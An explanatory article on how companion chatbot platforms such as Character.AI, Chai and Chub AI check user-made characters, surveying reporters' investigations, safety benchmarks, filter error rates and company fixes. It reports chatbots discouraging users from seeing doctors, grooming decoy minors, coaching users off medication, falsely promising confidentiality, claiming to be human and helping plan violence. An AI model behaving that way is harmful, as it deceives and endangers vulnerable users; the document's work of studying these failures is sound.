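# Moderation of user-made characters on companion chatbot platforms

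## How are user-made characters created, and where can a platform check them?

A companion chatbot platform is an online service where people hold continuing, often emotional or role-play conversations with AI characters. On Character.AI and rivals such as Chai and JanitorAI, users write the characters, and anyone can publish one for strangers to talk to. Some of these characters encourage behaviour that the platform's rules forbid. In November 2024, reporters at Futurism, a technology news site, tried a Character.AI character whose profile offered comfort and support to people with eating disorders. When they mentioned calling a helpline, the chatbot replied that it alone could help, and it later said that doctors knew nothing about the subject. Character.AI's employees did not write these replies, and the user who made the character quite possibly didn't write them either.

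### From the creation form to the conversation

A character on Character.AI starts as a form. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of role-play on the platform, list its text fields and their limits:

| Field | Required | Limit (letters) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | 20 | Identifies the character in chats and listings |
| Greeting | Yes | 4,096 | Opens every new conversation |
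| Tagline | No | 50 | Helps users find the character |
| Description | No | 500 | Gives a few sentences about the character |
| Definition | No | 32,000 | Tells the model how the character should behave and talk |

The definition field allows by far the most text, and a checkbox lets the creator keep it private. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) studied 16 platforms and found that most platforms and characters do not show users the full definition. Someone browsing may therefore see a 500-letter description while a text up to 64 times as long shapes the chat.

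The creator can also add a picture, a voice and up to five tags, and then chooses who can access the character. Only the creator can open a private character, while anyone with the link can open an unlisted one. Public characters, the default, also appear in search. Their profiles show a running count of chats or messages, which serves as a popularity score.

The platform then passes the creator's text to a large language model, which generates the character's replies. Kieserman and colleagues tested which fields reach the model. They built 40 copies of one character, put its age in a single field of each (tagline, description, greeting or definition), and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer. They then built 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and copies with more contradictions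 were more likely to give an age that appeared nowhere in their text.

A harmful instruction can sit in any field, so a check that skips any field can miss one. The creator's text influences the character's replies but does not determine them, and some creators put a disclaimer in the greeting to warn that they do not fully control what the character will say.

### How many characters there are, and what they are like

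*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) is the first large survey of user-made characters. Its data come from a crawler that ran from July 2024 to January 2025. The crawler started with the creators featured on the homepage, moved on to the accounts they followed, and took up to five characters from each user. It collected 3,023,955 characters and 1,266,245 user profiles. The analysis covers about 2.1 million English greetings.

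Most of what Lee and Joseph found looks like fan fiction. On a strict count, a quarter of the characters came from an existing fictional world or celebrity following, and on a looser count, just over half did. School crushes, neglectful boyfriends, arranged marriages and therapists recur. A character named "Psychologist" had 197 million chats, making it one of the ten most used in the sample. In one group of greetings, which Lee and Joseph call possibly alarming, someone discovers that the user self-harms and then offers comfort. They judge the large majority of the content relatively benign.

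Only 33% of the characters had a description, and only 4% had a definition. The 4% figure is probably too low, because a crawler cannot collect definitions that creators have hidden. Still, many characters seem to consist of little more than a name and an opening line, with the model generating the rest.

About 48,000 characters, 1.6% of the sample, drew over 80% of all interactions, while the median character had 373 interactions. A moderation team could plausibly read 48,000 profiles and so cover most of the conversations on the site. It would miss the less-used characters, which are likely to include those made for a small and vulnerable audience.

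The sample over-represents popular characters and active creators, and it is missing many characters with long greetings because of a crawler fault. It also contains no conversations, so it can't be used to measure how often chats turn harmful. Kieserman and colleagues collected more characters, 5.76 million between April and August 2025, but also no conversations. They studied 2,468 of these characters closely and found violent traits or acts in the text of 22% of the most popular and 12% of a random sample, though rarely in graphic language. Mafia bosses and kidnappers are common in romance fiction, and a rule against violent themes would remove about a fifth of the site's most popular characters.

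Users create new characters faster than people can read them, so software has to do the first sorting. Character.AI told Futurism in November 2024 that users created hundreds of thousands of characters every day. Even 200,000 a day would add up to 18 million in three months, which is the total Kieserman and colleagues cite for the whole platform in 2025. Either most new characters stay private or soon disappear, or one of the figures is wrong. The company told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that it had 37 people working on trust and safety at the end of September 2025, 16 of them moderators (eSafety, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, 2026). If creation continued at the 2024 rate, each moderator would have faced at least 12,500 new characters a day.

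### What the rules forbid and where a platform can enforce them

Character.AI's terms of service in November 2024 banned content that "glorifies self-harm", including eating disorders, and content that "constitutes sexual exploitation or abuse of a minor". Under a later version of its community guidelines, in a copy that the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas held in May 2026, users should be mindful when discussing self-harm, eating disorders or suicide and must not promote, glorify or encourage them. Enforcing this rule requires judging a user's attitude toward these subjects, which is much harder for software than detecting the subjects themselves.

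The company told Futurism that it moderated characters both by looking for violations itself and by responding to user reports. It used standard industry blocklists and its own, which it said it regularly expanded. A blocklist is a list of words or phrases that a platform refuses in a character's name, description or search. It is easy to run and works before anyone has chatted with the character. But because it matches words and not their meaning, it misses harmful ideas expressed in everyday language, and a longer list starts to block characters written to support recovery. It can also miss obvious cases. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI's creation form blocks some slurs and profanity, but they found a character whose text described it as a paedophile. They reported it, and it was still up several months later.

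After publication, staff or software can review the whole profile, including the definition that other users cannot read. This is the platform's main advantage over outside investigators. However, the profile shows only what the creator asked for, not how the model responds to it. Closing an account also may not remove the characters its owner made. Kieserman and colleagues checked 50 public characters that were missing from their creators' pages. In 37 cases, the creator's page was gone but the character still worked.

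A platform can also leave a character in place but make it harder to find. Chai told eSafety that it removed characters from its public feed and default search when its classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, flagged them as inappropriate for children. Character.AI said it offered under-18s a narrower set of characters. Such measures reduce chance encounters but do less to stop people who already have a link. Nomi, a smaller companion app, told the regulator that it did not let users share characters.

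Once a chat begins, the platform can check both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that in October 2024 the company announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line when they type certain keywords. A year later, a fixed list of terms still triggered the message for adults. For under-18s, the company also ran a classifier over the model's replies. The keyword trigger depends on how users phrase their distress, and it does not respond when a chatbot raises the subject first.

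An output filter checks the model's replies and withholds those that break the rules. It is the only one of these measures that works on the harmful words themselves. Character.AI told eSafety that it ran such filters on all the models behind its service, with stricter settings for minors. Reddit users in the role-play study described replies that stopped halfway and a filter that blocked cuddling but let degrading remarks through. It is unknown how often the filter fails. When asked for error rates, Character.AI said its methods did not translate into such a metric, and eSafety did not test any of the companies' answers.

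User reports fill some of the gaps. People can report a character for a range of reasons, according to the online safety organisation Internet Matters. Between July and September 2025, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm. It is hard to judge the size of the problem from these numbers, because a chat has one human participant and no bystanders, and someone who went looking for a harmful character has little reason to report it.

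Age checks control which characters a user can reach, but they don't change the characters themselves. During the same months, Character.AI relied on app-store ratings and the age users declared at sign-up, so a child who gave a false birth date got the adult version. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company announced an age-assurance system and said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November.

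### Harmful characters and harmful replies

These measures deal with two different problems. One is that some creators write characters to do harm. Futurism found characters that called themselves weight-loss coaches and said in their greetings that they would make the user thin and expected obedience. This text was public before any chat began, so a competent review of the profiles would have caught it.

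The comfort character's profile, by contrast, promised support, and the problem appeared only in its replies. Its creator may have written a controlling boyfriend into a hidden definition, or the model may have produced that behavior without being instructed to. An outsider usually cannot tell which, but the platform can, because it holds the definition.

Characters that don't look suspicious can also give harmful replies. Wei and colleagues put questions from a standard safety test to the 100 most popular characters on each of the 16 platforms, and to another 100 chosen at random from each default listing. These characters gave unsafe answers to a large share of the questions. The researchers suggest the models as a likely cause, because many platforms adapt theirs to stay in character and talk with fewer restrictions, which can weaken the original model's safeguards. They add that fiction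 needs villains, so an unsafe answer in a story is not always a fault. Some of the Reddit users whom Kieserman and colleagues studied complained that characters in wholesome family stories had started flirting with them.

Kieserman and colleagues leave open, however, whether a violent description always produces a violent chatbot.

Deleting a character solves the first problem but does little for the second, because the same model still generates replies for millions of others. Lee and Joseph note that a platform can easily put a warning label on a greeting but cannot easily control where the conversation goes next. Moderators cannot review a reply before publication, as they might a video, because it does not exist until the user has written something. Kieserman and colleagues therefore expect platforms will also have to audit what the models produce.

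In *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), Lu, Korshuk and colleagues at Chai describe how the company checked user-made characters. Creators at the time built a persona from a name, a picture and keywords such as "bubbly". Before release, Chai ran thousands of logged conversations through each new persona, sampled its replies, scored them with an automatic safety classifier and discarded personas that did badly. This tested how a character behaved, which cannot be done by reading its profile. A separate classifier screened the pictures, and the company kept logs of all conversations so that staff could trace any reply a user flagged.

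The evidence that it worked is weak. Lu and colleagues do not report how many personas failed or how often the classifier was wrong. They measured safety as the share of all words in a day's conversations that appeared on a list of words about hate, self-harm, sex and violence. This share fell after major updates in 2022 and 2023, but the updates changed the underlying model as well as the checks, so the fall cannot be attributed to the trial runs. The measure would also miss harmful replies in polite language, such as one that talked someone out of seeing a doctor.

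## What have investigators found, and how strong is the evidence?

Companies publish little about how often their checks fail, so most of the evidence comes from reporters, advocacy groups and a firm that studies online communities. They searched the platforms for harmful characters, read the profiles and, in most cases, talked to the chatbots. Many used decoy accounts, registered under a false age, usually a minor's, to see what the platform allows.

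### Futurism's investigations in late 2024

Futurism ran the longest series, five investigations of Character.AI in the last months of 2024. Its reporters searched the site using ordinary keywords and chatted with public characters, often posing as teenagers. They then told the company what they had found.

| Theme | Age the testers gave | Use of the characters | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
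| Suicide | 15, in one chat | Up to 1.5 million chats | Left the characters up, but the crisis message began to appear more often |
| Grooming of minors | 15 and 16 | Over 1,400 chats for one character | Removed all but one of those reported, and later that one too |
| Eating disorders | 16 | Over 13,900 chats for one character | Removed some, left others |
| Self-harm | 14 | Hundreds of thousands of chats across dozens of characters | No reply before publication |
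| School shooters and their victims | 14 | Over 157,400 chats for one character | Removed those reported, left others by the same creator |

*After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*, by Futurism's Harrison Dupré, describes a test of the crisis pop-up that Character.AI had just announced. In a first round of 16 conversations with characters that offered support to people in distress, the pop-up appeared in three, and testers could ignore it and carry on. One character, whose profile presented it as a helper for suicidal people, opened with a scene in which the user was about to attempt suicide.

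After Harrison Dupré contacted the company, more phrases triggered the pop-up. Sixteen conversations are too few to estimate how often it failed, and the result applies to a trigger list that soon changed. But a crisis message should appear every time a user directly states suicidal intent, so even a few failures are serious.

Character.AI came closest to admitting a moderation failure when it responded to a report on grooming. Futurism's *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots That Groom Users* (2024) describes characters whose public profiles stated a sexual interest in children. When a decoy gave her age as 15, one of them flattered her, asked her to keep their contact secret and turned the conversation sexual. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a Purdue University professor who studies online child sex offenders, read the logs and recognised the behaviour as grooming.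 Character.AI replied that its proactive moderation (its own search for violations) should have caught some of the terms, and that it had changed the product. Reporters could still find similar profiles after that.

In the eating-disorder investigation, Futurism found that even characters claiming expertise in recovery gave diet advice instead of referring the user to a professional. Many of the self-harm characters similarly offered support in their profiles but opened with graphic scenes. Futurism saw no helpline message even when its 14-year-old decoy said she was injuring herself.

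The last investigation, Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024), covered role-play set during school shootings and characters that imitated the killers, often as friends or boyfriends. Other characters imitated murdered children, the youngest aged six. The homepage also began recommending shooter characters to the 14-year-old decoy, which is more troubling than a search result because a child could meet such a character without looking for it. But the account had already opened many similar characters, which may have prompted the recommendations. The company then announced that it would filter the characters available to minors and narrow their access to topics such as crime and violence, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

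Together, the five investigations show that characters that broke the platform's rules were public, easy to find and open to accounts registered to teenagers. We can't use them to estimate how common such characters were, because the reporters chose the search words and wrote about the rule-breaking characters they found. We also can't tell from them how many minors encountered one.

A high chat count may come from a small number of devoted users, so it is weaker evidence of a character's reach than it seems. One creator of more than 20 killer characters had personally logged 244,500 chats on the platform, about nine times the total for that creator's most popular Sandy Hook character. Still, the characters in the table were not obscure, since even the least used had almost four times as many chats as the median character in Lee and Joseph's survey.

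### The shooter characters in 2026

In March 2026, fifteen months after its first report, Futurism looked again for characters based on school shooters. A quick keyword search found some that imitated several of the same killers, with their names and photographs, and some profiles showed thousands of interactions. One account hosted 24 characters based on real mass killers, but Futurism does not say whether it belonged to the creator it had written about in 2024. CNN independently found several school-shooter characters that month, including one that used a killer's photograph.

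Some of these characters may have been left over from 2024, but at least one was created after the first report, because it imitated the man who attacked an adult education centre in Sweden in February 2025. It used the killer's real name, and the creation form did not block it.

In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) looks back on the series and calls the company's approach "deeply reactive". The removals fit that description: they repeatedly followed a reporter's email and often stopped at the characters named in it. But reporters can find only the characters that Character.AI's checks missed, so their keyword searches can't show how many shooter characters the company blocked. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said that the platform was still running but would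 close if no suitable buyer came forward.

### Characters that imitate real offenders and victims

In March 2025, Megan Garcia found a character on Character.AI that imitated her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with the site's chatbots, and Garcia was suing the company. Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*, reports that her lawyers found several more such characters with a simple search. The profiles used Setzer's picture, and the lawyers said that one offered calls in his voice. Character.AI removed the characters and said it was adding to its blocklist to stop users from creating similar ones.

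A full name is about the easiest thing for a blocklist to catch. Setzer's name had been in the news for five months in connection with a lawsuit against the company, but the form still accepted it.

Earlier, in 2024, the BBC found characters imitating two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. That year, the company also apologised to the family of Jennifer Crecente, who was murdered at 18, and removed a character someone had made of her.

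Doubts about how testers behave matter much less for profiles that use a dead child's name and photograph. Such a profile breaks the platform's rule against impersonation before anyone starts a chat, so one screenshot is enough to prove the violation. Much of the harm also falls on the child's family.

Characters that imitate offenders pose a different danger, which lies mostly in the conversation. In October 2025, the reporter Effie Webb told a character called "Bestie Epstein", after the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, that she was a child. It kept coaxing her to share secrets, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children*. Fortune reported that the character had logged more than 3,000 conversations. The Bureau's *Children and chatbots* (2025) explains that Webb came across the character while monitoring the site, and that its role-play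 cast her as someone being exploited on Epstein's island. She also found "doctor" and "therapist" characters that claimed to be human, and one character that suggested meeting in person.

Character.AI removed the characters the Bureau had flagged, but Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* describes more Epstein characters on the site after the company had ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Users with accounts registered to minors could no longer hold full conversations with these characters, but they could still read the scene descriptions and generate images from them. The company also deleted an Epstein character and a Sandy Hook simulation after the San Francisco outlet Gazetteer SF asked about them, according to an editor's note in its article *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, 'Diddy party' simulators*.

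### Counts across five platforms

Almost all of this reporting concerns Character.AI. The broadest comparison with its rivals is Graphika's *Character Flaws*, published in March 2025. Graphika, a company that maps online communities, searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for characters live on 31 January 2025. Its analysts used separate search terms for each platform and type of harm.

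Investigators found more than 10,000 characters or scenarios that sexualised minors across five platforms. Nearly all were on Chub AI, where 7,140 were labelled as sexualised underage girls and about 4,000 more were labelled as other abuse scenarios. The other four platforms had just over 100 between them. Fortune separately reported scenarios of this kind on Chub AI, though its count was lower, at more than 500.

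The gap between Chub AI and the other platforms is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Graphika counted labels, and creators have less reason to label such characters honestly on platforms that forbid them. Graphika found creators who described characters as adults while presenting them as children. Its analysts did not talk to any of these characters, so the figure does not measure how the chatbots replied.

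Graphika found far fewer hateful and violent extremist characters, including mass shooters, with no more than 50 on any platform among tens or hundreds of thousands of user-made characters. This is the best available evidence that such characters are rare, but it is probably an undercount because the analysts searched only a sample of keywords. In 2026, Futurism found a single account with 24 killer characters, nearly half of Graphika's maximum for a whole platform. A few dedicated creators may make most of these characters, in which case suspending accounts would achieve more than deleting characters one at a time.

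Graphika gives no total for eating disorder and self-harm characters, but it traces many of them to existing communities on X and Tumblr that adopted the character-making tools early and swapped advice on building them. Some characters act as companions who claim to share the user's illness and praise its symptoms. Others act as coaches who insult the user to get them to eat less. Graphika's analysts chatted with several on Character.AI and got replies like those Futurism had reported. They also easily got similar language from general-purpose chatbots, so users could still find it if the characters were removed.

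Graphika's figures are nearly two years old, and the market has changed since. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in June that dozens of small chatbot sites had launched as the large companies came under pressure, and that banned users had looked for platforms with fewer restrictions. Hardly anyone has studied these sites.

### Tests of popular characters

Two American child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, looked for characters that a child might like instead of searching for harmful ones by keyword. A keyword search would tend to skew the sample towards harmful characters. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published in September 2025, adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened a Character.AI account for each. They picked ten characters to suit each child's interests, all with at least 5,000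 previous interactions. Many were celebrities or came from films and television.

The researchers talked to each character for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five. They kept the 26 characters that offered ideas of their own and asked questions, and talked to those for another 30 to 60 minutes. In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful interactions:

| Category | Harmful interactions |
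|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

A character from *Star Wars*, for example, advised a 13-year-old on how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking prescribed medication. A moderator reading profiles would have no reason to flag a film heroine. The groups also published their own character, which went live immediately with no sign of a safety review.

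The groups counted each harmful reply as one interaction, so a single long seduction scene could add dozens to the total. They don't say how many replies they received altogether. The total therefore doesn't show what share of conversations or characters were harmful. The "emotional manipulation" category included chatbots that claimed to be human or complained of being left alone, which some readers will find less alarming than the rest. Without that category, 496 harmful replies remain, or about one every six minutes.

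The testers sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves, and in several published examples the tester posing as a child welcomes and encourages the romance. Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, objected in a statement quoted by Futurism that this kind of testing "does not mirror typical user behavior". He is right that nobody should assume an ordinary teenager meets a harmful reply every five or six minutes. But the ban on sexual role-play with minors has to work for unusual users too, including a lonely 13-year-old who plays along. The output filter blocked some explicit replies, but the conversations then continued. Character.AI holds chat logs that could show typical use, but Ruoti's quoted statement gave no figures from them.

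Therapist characters are among the most used on the site. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested four of the most popular and one psychiatrist character for *No license required*, a report for the consumer groups U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America. The five characters had 18.6 million interactions in total, over 100 times as many as the busiest shooter character in Futurism's 2024 report. One researcher played an adult unhappy with their antidepressants and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

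The chatbots urged caution at first, but as the conversations went on, two began to support the user in coming off the medication under the chatbot's guidance and supplied a plan. One of the two told the user to set professional advice aside. All five promised confidentiality, although Character.AI's privacy policy allows the company to collect chats and share user data with third parties. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) had complained about the same false promise seven months earlier.

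Hengesbach and Winters say that this was not a comprehensive review. They used one tester and one conversation per character, so their results cannot establish how often a therapist character would give such advice. The test does show that a short check can mislead, because a moderator who sent a few messages to either character would have seen sensible warnings and approved the character.

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT and Character.AI. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. On Character.AI, they got help with finding targets and obtaining weapons 83.3% of the time. This much-quoted figure measures help with planning violence, not the share of characters that are harmful or the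 number of killer characters on the site.

Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help, including several unrelated to user-made characters, so much of the problem lies in the models. Character.AI stood out for actively encouraging violence in seven cases, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigor. Of these tests, only Wei and colleagues' benchmark of 16 platforms drew characters at random, so the others' failure rates can't be generalized to a whole platform.

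### Effects on users

Evidence on whether these characters change what people do is much more limited. The psychologists who commented on Futurism's findings were reacting to profiles and transcripts that reporters had produced, so they could judge whether a reply was dangerous but not how it affected a real user.

Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, warns against treating killer characters as a cause of violence. He suspects that most people who open one are curious or belong to the long-standing fandom of notorious murderers. He sees no reason to think such chats generally lead to violence, and compares them to violent video games, which research has not found to make the average player more violent. He makes an exception for people with severe mental health problems, because a chatbot that agrees with everything may confirm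 their delusions.

Most of the cases Allen describes, including the following three, involve chatbots that were not imitating murderers. Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in 2021, believed that his AI girlfriend was an angel. Alex Taylor, whom police shot dead in 2025 after he wielded a knife, believed that OpenAI had murdered a ChatGPT persona he was attached to. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother in the belief that she had spied on him and tried to poison him, and his AI companion allegedly reinforced that paranoia. Allen also cites the extremism researcher Matt Kriner, who says that would-be attackers have already built and talked to chatbots based on the Columbine killers. This shows that they shared an interest in the killers, but they may well have had it before they used the chatbots. Peter Langman, a psychologist who studies school shooters, told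 Futurism that such a chatbot would not cause an attack but might "lower the threshold" for someone already on that path.

The case for harm is stronger for eating disorders, though it rests on research into other media. Kendrin Sonneville, who studies eating-disorder prevention at the University of Michigan, told Futurism that the effects of pro-anorexia messages from chatbots are not yet well studied. She said older kinds of pro-anorexia content raise the risk of disordered eating, and that chatbots seem to increase exposure because the conversation continues and adapts to the user. She also thought that people who seek out these characters are probably already at high risk. If so, they are the users a platform most needs to protect, but it is hard to tell how much the chats harm them, because someone who gets worse after months of chatting might have got worse anyway.

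## Why did the gaps persist after repeated fixes?

Character.AI could have caught some of the characters it missed with a simple blocklist. A few hundred full names would cover the best-known mass killers. The list would sometimes match an innocent person with the same name or a character made for a history lesson, but the creation form could hold those characters for a moderator instead of refusing them.

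In other cases the company already knew about the problem. Futurism found in late 2024 that characters it had flagged to Character.AI were still live after the company had promised improvements. One, whose public profile said he tried to force himself on the user, had over 80,000 conversations. A year later, eSafety found that Character.AI did not ban or suspend users when it detected them asking for new child sexual abuse material, although it did when the model's reply contained such material.

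Some rivals did even less. In September 2025, Nomi and Chub AI had no trust and safety staff and did not check messages and replies across all their models. Chub AI took no action on self-harm and withdrew from Australia when eSafety began asking questions.

Daniel Siegel, who co-wrote Graphika's study of five platforms, thinks such failures probably come from a lack of resources and experience, not malice. In CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, he adds that the incentive to moderate varies widely between platforms. His explanation is plausible for a start-up with no moderators, but it doesn't explain why Character.AI, which had moderators, was still hosting school-shooter characters in March 2026.

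### Coded language and dark fiction

Some characters would be hard to catch even with a large budget. Communities that promote eating disorders or self-harm use coded terms and switch to new ones when a platform blocks them, so a blocklist tends to be out of date.

Fiction is even harder to moderate, because it legitimately deals with murder, abuse and despair. The same opening scene could begin a story about surviving an illness or one that celebrates it. Wei and colleagues accept that stories need villains, but they found that villain and criminal characters gave more unsafe answers than other characters on the same platform. They worry when such characters give advice that would work in the real world. A platform could let a villain threaten the hero but not explain how to commit fraud. It would have to enforce that rule by checking replies, because an acceptable villain's profile may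 look the same as an unacceptable one's.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful characters are rare. Suppose users create 300,000 characters a day, and 0.1% of them break the rules. A filter that catches 95% of the rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would correctly flag 285 characters a day and wrongly flag 2,997.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
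|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Harmless | 2,997 | 296,703 | 299,700 |
| Total | 3,282 | 296,718 | 300,000 |

Only about 9% of the flags are right. If the platform deleted everything the filter flagged, it would remove more than ten harmless characters for each harmful one, so people have to check the flags. If 16 moderators, the number Character.AI had, shared the work, each would check 205 characters a day. At two minutes per character, that would take each moderator nearly seven hours and leave little time for user reports. The filter also misses 15 harmful characters a day, or almost 5,500 a year.

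Reducing false alarms would help the moderators more than catching the last few rule-breakers. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless characters instead of 1%, about half of its flags would be right. Matching a notorious killer's full name probably produces few false alarms already, so false alarms don't justify missing those characters. These percentages are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with real ones because Character.AI gave eSafety no error rates.

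### Tests of the characters' replies

The benchmark by Wei and colleagues, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, is the widest test of how these characters reply. It uses 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, an existing safety test that covers 16 kinds of harm, including toxic language, fraud and illegal activity. On each of 16 platforms, the researchers split the questions among 100 popular characters, and again among 100 random ones, so each character got 50. They asked each question in a new chat, and a model called MD-Judge rated the answers.

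On average, the 16 platforms gave answers judged unsafe to 65.1% of the questions. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7% on the same questions. The platforms' rates ranged from just under 39% on LoveScape to about 80% on Joyland, while every general-purpose model stayed below 25%. Character.AI, the company that reporters have examined most closely, had the third-lowest rate of the platforms. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content still failed on 46% of the questions about it.

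Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight, including Character.AI. The largest gaps were about ten percentage points. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures could make popular characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason to avoid such measures. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it, since users may simply like dramatic stories with dangerous characters.

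The 65.1% figure comes from the benchmark's harder questions, which the researchers chose deliberately, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get unsafe answers. The benchmark has no category specifically about self-harm or eating disorders. The researchers also asked single questions, which can't reveal harm that develops over a long conversation. MD-Judge agreed with human raters on 85% of a sample of 500 answers. The comparison with general-purpose models is more reliable than the rate itself, because both groups answered the same questions and had the same judge.

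Wei and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify the less safe characters from traits such as personality, occupation and relationship to the user. It reached an F1-score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged characters that are less safe, and recall, the share of less safe characters that are flagged, so it is high only when both are high.

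This result is less useful for moderation than it sounds. The researchers left borderline characters out of the test, but a real platform would have to judge them. For adult content alone, the best score was 0.59. Cruel and manipulative personalities were among the least safe, so deleting every character the classifier flagged would remove many fictional villains. The classifier would be better used to choose which characters moderators test first, or to warn creators while they write, which Wei and colleagues also propose.

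Characters with harmless profiles can also give harmful replies in longer conversations. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine vulnerable users, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. A clinical psychologist helped select the user profiles. On Character.AI, the researchers chose two neutral characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, and avoided any with openly toxic traits. Of 1,586 replies, 35.7% were harmful, compared with 15.2% on Replika, a companion app built around a single persona.

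Most of the harmful replies were warm in tone. When a simulated user said they intended to do something dangerous, 60.3% of the supportive replies on Character.AI were harmful, often because the chatbot agreed when it should have objected. A filter for hostile language would miss many of these replies.

The simulated users steered the conversations towards risky subjects, so 35.7% is not the rate in everyday use. Another model, GPT-5, classified replies as harmful or not, and its labels matched human labels on 86.8% of the 250 Replika exchanges that the researchers checked. The 35.7% figure also can't represent Character.AI as a whole, because the researchers tested only two characters.

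Filters built for companion chats are improving, but they still make many mistakes. In *CompanionSafe* (October 2026), Liao, Li and colleagues presented a guardrail that reads a conversation and judges the latest reply. They trained it on simulated conversations that had gone wrong, labelling each one safe up to the last acceptable reply and unsafe once the first harmful reply was added, so that the guardrail learned where the trouble began. Timing matters because 84% of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe did so after the first reply.

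The guardrail classified 73.5% of 857 test examples correctly, with an F1-score of 0.77. Based on those figures, it caught 390 of 528 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 89 of 329 safe ones. That is a false-alarm rate of 27%, compared with 1% in the invented example. If one reply in a thousand were harmful, about one flag in 370 would be correct. Claude Sonnet 5, a much larger general-purpose model, was about as accurate, at 72.0%, while existing safety filters scored between 47% and 60%.

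The guardrail did worse on real conversations. Judging by its reported scores, it caught about a third of the 420 harmful conversations in a set of 1,391. Liao and colleagues report no trial on a live platform. At this level of accuracy, a platform could use the guardrail to prioritise conversations for review, but blocking every flagged reply would disrupt many harmless chats.

### Character.AI's fixes from 2024 to 2026

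In October 2024, after the first lawsuit over a teenager's death, Character.AI said it had removed some characters and was looking for others that broke its rules, TechRadar reported. Deleting characters does not stop their creators from making similar ones.

The crisis pop-up announced that month, which responds to users' messages, at first did not appear in most of Futurism's test conversations. A year later, Character.AI told eSafety that it directed users to help when it detected material about self-harm or eating disorders. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not do so even for self-harm. If those answers are accurate, Character.AI's referrals are one of the clearer improvements.

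In December 2024, the company introduced a separate model for teenagers, meant to steer replies away from sensitive or suggestive content, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Schwartz's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that the model was also supposed to end romantic role-play with teenagers. Unlike deleting characters, changing the model affects the replies of every character a teenager talks to. But ParentsTogether Action's tests, published nine months later, still found grooming and sexual exploitation. Nobody had run the same tests on the old model, so the new one may have reduced the problem without solving it.

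Character.AI then introduced weekly reports for parents in March 2025. They showed how much time a child spent on the platform and which characters the child talked to most, but not the conversations, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). A parent reading them would therefore have no sign of a harmful chat if the character looked innocent.

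In September 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over characters based on Disney films, and Character.AI removed characters in response. It took down existing profiles but did not change the model. The removals suggest that the company could find characters by name when a rights holder demanded it.

The platform made its largest change on 25 November 2025, when it removed open-ended chat for users under 18, as eSafety confirms. This affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company said regulators had asked how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". So the company was no longer relying on better filters to make these chats safe for minors. Futurism noted that the announcement cited no internal safety research.

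Ending teenagers' chats protects them from harmful replies more reliably than any filter, provided the platform can tell which users are teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that the planned age checks were questioned from the start. The change did not remove harmful characters or alter what adults could do with them.

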